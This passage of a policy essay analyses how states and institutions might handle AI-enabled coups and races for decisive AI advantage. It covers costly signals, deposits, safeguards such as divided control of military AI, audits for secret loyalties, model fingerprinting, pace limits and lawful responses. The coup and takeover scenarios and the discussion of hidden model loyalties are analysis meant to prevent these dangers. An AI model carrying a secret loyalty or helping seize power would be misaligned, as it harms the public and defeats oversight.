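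Suppose the government tries to prove its good intentions by spending a fortune on foreign aid. This is a sunk cost, which it pays whatever it does later. A restrained government would pay up to 20 to avoid the war, while an aggressive one would pay up to 70, because it would avoid the war and also get to dominate its rival. An aggressive government would therefore match any gift a restrained one was willing to make, so the rival couldn't tell from the aid which kind it faced. Costly gestures can show resolve in an ordinary crisis, because a state that is bluffing may not want to pay for them. Here, though, the aggressive government has the most to gain from looking harmless. Giving up weapons would be different if it also made domination harder.

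A deposit that the United States would lose by breaking a promise not to attack a rival works better than a gift. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. The host could destroy the chips if the United States attacked a rival. American forces might try to capture the chips first, but they would then have to strike the rival and the host at the same time.

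One problem with all these penalties for breaking a promise is that they become less reliable as power shifts. A deposit that looks enormous to a country today might look trivial once AI has multiplied its economy. A dominant country would also have less to fear from foreign anger, and its voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an enemy.

The second is that intentions change. Suppose a restrained government might become aggressive before it gains its lead, and the penalty is too small to stop it if it does. War costs the rival 20 and domination costs it 100, so it will wait only if the chance of such a change is 20% or less. If the chance is 5% a year, it reaches about 19% after four years and 23% after five. The rival could trust the current president completely and still attack because it didn't trust his successor. (The paper's appendix applies this condition to a promise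 that would bind an aggressive government too, but in that case the change shouldn't matter.)

The rival's uncertainty makes it easier to reassure. The rival may doubt that a decisive lead is possible, that the United States will get one, or that the United States would use one to destroy other countries. If it puts the first two chances at 80% each and the third at 50%, the combined danger is 32%, which is above its limit of 20%. American policy would only have to lower the third chance from 50% to about 31% to prevent a war. Patell and Guest think several modest measures, such as steady diplomacy, stronger congressional control over first strikes, and AI systems trained to respect other countries' sovereignty, might together achieve something like this.

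Some of these measures could cause alarm. If the Pentagon announced strict new rules for secret AI-designed weapons, a rival might conclude that such weapons were nearly ready.

A president who promises not to misuse an automated army has the same problem as the United States in this game. Generals can believe him only if breaking his word carries a penalty that he couldn't cancel once he commanded that army.

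### Which safeguards could reassure a rival?

Forethought proposes many safeguards to make AI-enabled coups harder. Some could also calm people who fear a coup, but only if the person they fear would find the safeguards difficult to remove and others could see that they were still in place.

| Safeguard | Who could remove it | What a rival could check |
|---|---|---|
| AI that refuses to help with any coup | The developer, or anyone else who can retrain the model | How the released version behaves, but not whether an unrestricted copy exists |
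| Divided control of military AI | A head of state, if legislators and judges allow it or can't stop it | Whether the army's systems reject an order that lacks the required approvals |
| Shared access to the best models | The developer, or a government that classifies them | How strong the shared model is, but not whether the developer has a stronger one |
| Audits for secret loyalties | The developer, unless a law or contract requires them | How much the auditors saw, and whether they find loyalties that testers have planted |

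An AI's refusal to help with coups is attractive because it protects every side, but it is hard to define. In a real crisis, the president and the legislature might each accuse the other of breaking the law, and Forethought admits it isn't clear how an AI should interpret the law when the parties contradict each other. A system that refused to use force for either side until a court ruled might be easier for both to trust than one that chose a side itself.

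Where the model runs also matters. If the army uses it on the developer's computers, the developer can block forbidden uses, and the president can't lift the restriction alone. That protects the public from the president, but it gives the president no protection from the developer. A contract that let either of them veto dangerous uses would be more reassuring than one that gave only one of them a veto.

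Divided control of military AI is probably the easiest safeguard to verify. Forethought recommends that orders either pass through several officials or require approval from several senior ones, perhaps with a judicial veto. It also recommends that armies develop their AI with systems from several independent projects, so that a secret loyalty built into one developer's system couldn't spread through the whole force. Legislators could watch an exercise in which a commander gave an unapproved order and the machines refused it, but they would still need to know that nobody had changed the software afterwards.

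Developers can address that problem by taking a digital fingerprint of the audited model, a short code calculated from its contents, and storing copies in several safe places. If the fingerprint of the model in use still matches, nobody has altered it since the audit, though a match doesn't show that the audit was any good. To give auditors the best chance of finding problems, Forethought wants them to see the model's internals, its training data and, ideally, the code and its full history of changes.

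Forethought proposes sharing access to AI, with different rules for different abilities. It would share strategic advice widely, give hacking tools first to the people who protect critical systems, and restrict military abilities but have several government bodies oversee them. Opposition parties and courts would then have capable AI of their own. However, the developer could secretly give them a weaker model, and each new recipient adds a risk of misuse.

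Forethought concedes that a leader on the way to seizing power could remove many of these safeguards. But removing one in public would warn others, because a president has few innocent reasons to stop the army's drones from refusing illegal orders. Forethought also thinks some leaders would consider seizing power only if they saw a clear opportunity. A warning is useful only if people can respond to it lawfully. If they can't, a frightened general may conclude from it that this is the last moment to act.

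### RAND's plan to ride out the transition

States could also focus less on each other's promises and more on making themselves harder to dominate. Frelinger and Mueller propose a plan for this called "AGI Rideout". They think an all-out race is dangerous because states expect whoever reaches AGI first to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Under their plan, the United States would make its AI industry resilient, so that attacking it would achieve less, and learn to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons quickly. The plan is inspired by the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, and it doesn't aim to win the AGI race or slow it.

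A resilient country loses less if its rival gets ahead, and the rival gains less by striking. In the first numerical example, raising L from 0 to 2 and lowering F from 8 to 7 would raise the threshold from 40% to 75%. A country can become more resilient on its own, without trusting anyone.

Mazarr proposes a similar strategy called "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Each would also improve its intelligence gathering, keep up in AI, and protect its ability to retaliate. By Patell and Guest's reasoning, the promise alone would prove little. But a country that could survive an attack and strike back wouldn't have to trust the promise completely.

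An anonymous blog review of the Rideout paper, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), lists five assumptions behind the race: the United States gets to AGI first, the benefits come quickly, rivals don't attack, the lead lasts, and society copes with the disruption. If each were 80% likely and they were independent, the chance that all five held would be only 33%. The review agrees with RAND that a strategy relying on all of them is fragile, but it raises many objections to Rideout, including these:

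- China might see the hardening of American datacentres as preparation for a conflict.
- Frelinger and Mueller doubt that states can tell when a rival is close to AGI, yet they want a new intelligence centre to spot dangerous AI developments.
- If AI improved itself fast enough, a country that tried to ride out the transition might only postpone its defeat.

The objection about intelligence has a fair answer, since noticing a specific new weapon may be easier than judging whether a rival has crossed a vague threshold. The objection about self-improving AI is more serious, but how serious depends on whether nuclear forces and command systems could survive a much more capable opponent. Fearon thinks they probably could.

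Rideout is less suitable for struggles within a country. A legislature could prepare to keep meeting, communicating and paying the police if somebody disabled its normal systems. But protecting the army's AI against all outside interference would also protect a president who turned the army on his opponents.

### Would agreed limits on pace help?

Slower progress would give rivals more time to catch up with a leader, test its systems and put safeguards in place. In September 2026, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called on the leading labs to improve their models more slowly. Altman and Musk quickly backed the call, Hassabis backed it more cautiously, and the White House pushed back, according to veteran AI researcher Goertzel's critical response, *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (2026).

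Amodei gave more detail in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that November. He wants laws that require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the labs, and let the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause but suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

Altman and Brockman made a different proposal at the end of the month, as The Next Web reported. They want labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits would change over time.

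A waiting period and a ceiling could affect a leader's position very differently. Suppose one company is 180 days ahead. If every company must wait 75 days between generations, the leader starts and finishes each wait first, so it stays 180 days ahead. A waiting period that applied only to the leader would shorten its lead by 75 days each time. If there is a ceiling instead, and the leader needs six months to show that its safeguards are adequate, its competitor reaches the ceiling in the meantime and closes the gap.

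A ceiling also needs a measure of ability that rivals trust. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in December that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. The agreement would do little to reassure a company that suspected its competitor of gaming the measure.

Many critics think such rules would entrench the companies that are already ahead. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported. Large companies can afford testing and lawyers more easily than small ones can, and they would help decide what counts as safe. Agreements between states could have a similar problem. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, some contributors propose replacing traditional arms control with an "AI cartel" that would separate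 military from civilian uses. States outside the cartel might fear it more than they feared any single member.

The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, describes a fallback plan that makes this fear easy to understand. If a global pause is impossible, the leading companies that take safety seriously would pause together for as long as their joint lead lasted. They would spend that time on safety research and release superintelligence just before a reckless competitor could. He considers this plan dangerous but better than the alternatives.

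In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that this plan amounts to openly racing to dominate. He thinks both plans rest on the idea that "we are the good guys" and so should build dangerous AI before anyone else. Outsiders would have to trust a few people, mostly in one country, when those people were most powerful. The plan repeats the argument for a well-meaning actor, but with a group of companies instead of a single one.

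AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes a plan that would leave the leaders much less entrenched. In its scenario, humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies around the world catch up. States also make sure they can destroy one another's computing power if the agreement fails. There would be no leader to fear, but many more people would have powerful AI, and the threat to destroy datacentres would bring back the problems of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

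A limit on the pace of AI development is most likely to calm rivals if it lets others catch up and applies to secret government projects as well as companies. If it slowed only the companies, their executives would have good reason to worry about what the president was building in secret.

### Does publicising the danger feed it?

Warning about power grabs might give someone the idea of attempting one, or frighten a leader into acting first. 80,000 Hours worries about this, and Clark has the same worry about preventive war. In RAND's exercises, Predd and colleagues found that players who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response.

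Keeping quiet about AGI is also risky. In his talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (2025), former US defence official Mark Beall recalls that many people considered it an "info hazard" to brief Washington on AGI. He thinks their silence left officials unaware of the problem. AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* estimates that in 2025 only a handful of people in the US government understood what was happening. It argues that if officials remain ignorant, the heads of the AI labs will make the decisions.

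Officials can become alarmed even if nobody briefs them. Beall says that a well-known book on machine learning stood conspicuously on a shelf behind Xi Jinping, and that the Defense Department's leaders saw it as a very clear sign of the stakes. The book may have been such a sign, but it was weak evidence of China's plans.

A warning can change both what people fear and what they can gain. Suppose it raises an executive's estimate of the chance of a presidential coup from 10% to 20%. She still waits if her preemption threshold is 40%, but she strikes if it is 14%. Suppose the same warning also persuades legislators to divide control of military AI and inspect the company's models, which lowers F from 9.5 to 8 and raises her threshold from 14% to 40%. She can then believe the warning and still wait. But fear can spread in a day and a new law may take a year, so she may strike before these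 controls are in place.

That is a reason to publish warnings along with specific safeguards, and to start before anyone is able to seize power. Public warnings also reach ordinary citizens, who can't stage an AI-enabled coup but can vote, protest and support limits on their leaders. A secret briefing for a president and a few executives reaches the people who could seize power and leaves out most of those who could restrain them. In the study of 25 ways to reduce anti-democratic attitudes, telling people that democracy could collapse made them less willing to accept undemocratic practices, which gives some support to public warnings.

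By late 2026, staying silent about the dangers of AGI was hardly an option, since Goertzel describes them as a mass concern that had drawn in senators, foreign ministries and stock markets. The remaining choice is mostly what to say about them. "Whoever controls this technology will rule the world" makes the prize sound enormous to an ambitious person and waiting sound fatal to a frightened one. "Nobody should be able to command the army's AI alone" describes the same danger but also suggests a remedy. People who issue warnings should also say whether they have evidence that a particular person is planning a coup or only mean that someone could carry one out. Leaving this unclear may make an innocent rival look guilty.

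### False alarms and lawful responses

The danger becomes a more useful excuse as people take it more seriously. A defence of MAIM in AI Frontiers calls the threat of sabotage "proportionate and justifiable" when a rival is bidding for complete power. Even if that is right, a government that wants to cripple a competitor then has a reason to claim that the competitor is making such a bid. A president could make the same claim about an AI company, much as Chile's officers justified their coup with Plan Z.

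The law can make false accusations less rewarding by keeping accusers from benefiting from them. If the president suspects a company of plotting to seize power, he could ask a judge for an order to disconnect its systems from the army, preserve its records and let independent auditors examine its models. The order should expire after a few weeks unless the judge renews it. While it is in force, a court-appointed custodian should hold the models, and the president should have no right to use them. This would give a president who feared a plot the protection he needed, but he would gain little by inventing one to get the models.

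An executive who suspects the president of planning a power grab can go to legislators, courts, inspectors or the press. Forethought recommends strong protection for whistleblowers, and AI systems that alert independent bodies when somebody asks for help with a coup. Such alerts would sometimes be wrong, so they should trigger an investigation rather than an automatic shutdown. The executive's company might also have a contractual right to withdraw its services from an unlawful operation. But if the company switched off the army's AI on suspicion alone, it would appear to be plotting a coup itself.

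Existing American law leaves gaps that a president could exploit. Patell and Guest point out that he must normally tell congressional committees about a covert action before it begins, but exceptions could let him keep most of Congress uninformed indefinitely. One proposed reform of the president's war powers would have covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. It might not have covered a first strike by AI systems, which could involve no soldiers and end within hours.

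States have fewer lawful options against each other. They can demand consultations, impose sanctions or ask for inspections. The UN Charter permits self-defence against an armed attack, and many lawyers accept it against an imminent one, but a rival's lead in AI is not an actual or imminent attack. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran offers one model. Any participant could report a serious violation, and UN sanctions would then return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. An AI agreement could work similarly, giving a frightened state an alternative to attacking. The penalty would have to be mild enough to reverse if the accusation proved false.

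Within a country, all these remedies depend on people or machines that will carry out a court's order against the president. Once he alone commands a fully automated army, a court can't make him obey. Legislators can prevent this most easily while the army still needs soldiers, by refusing to fund automated units until the army shows that no single person can command enough of them to stage a coup.
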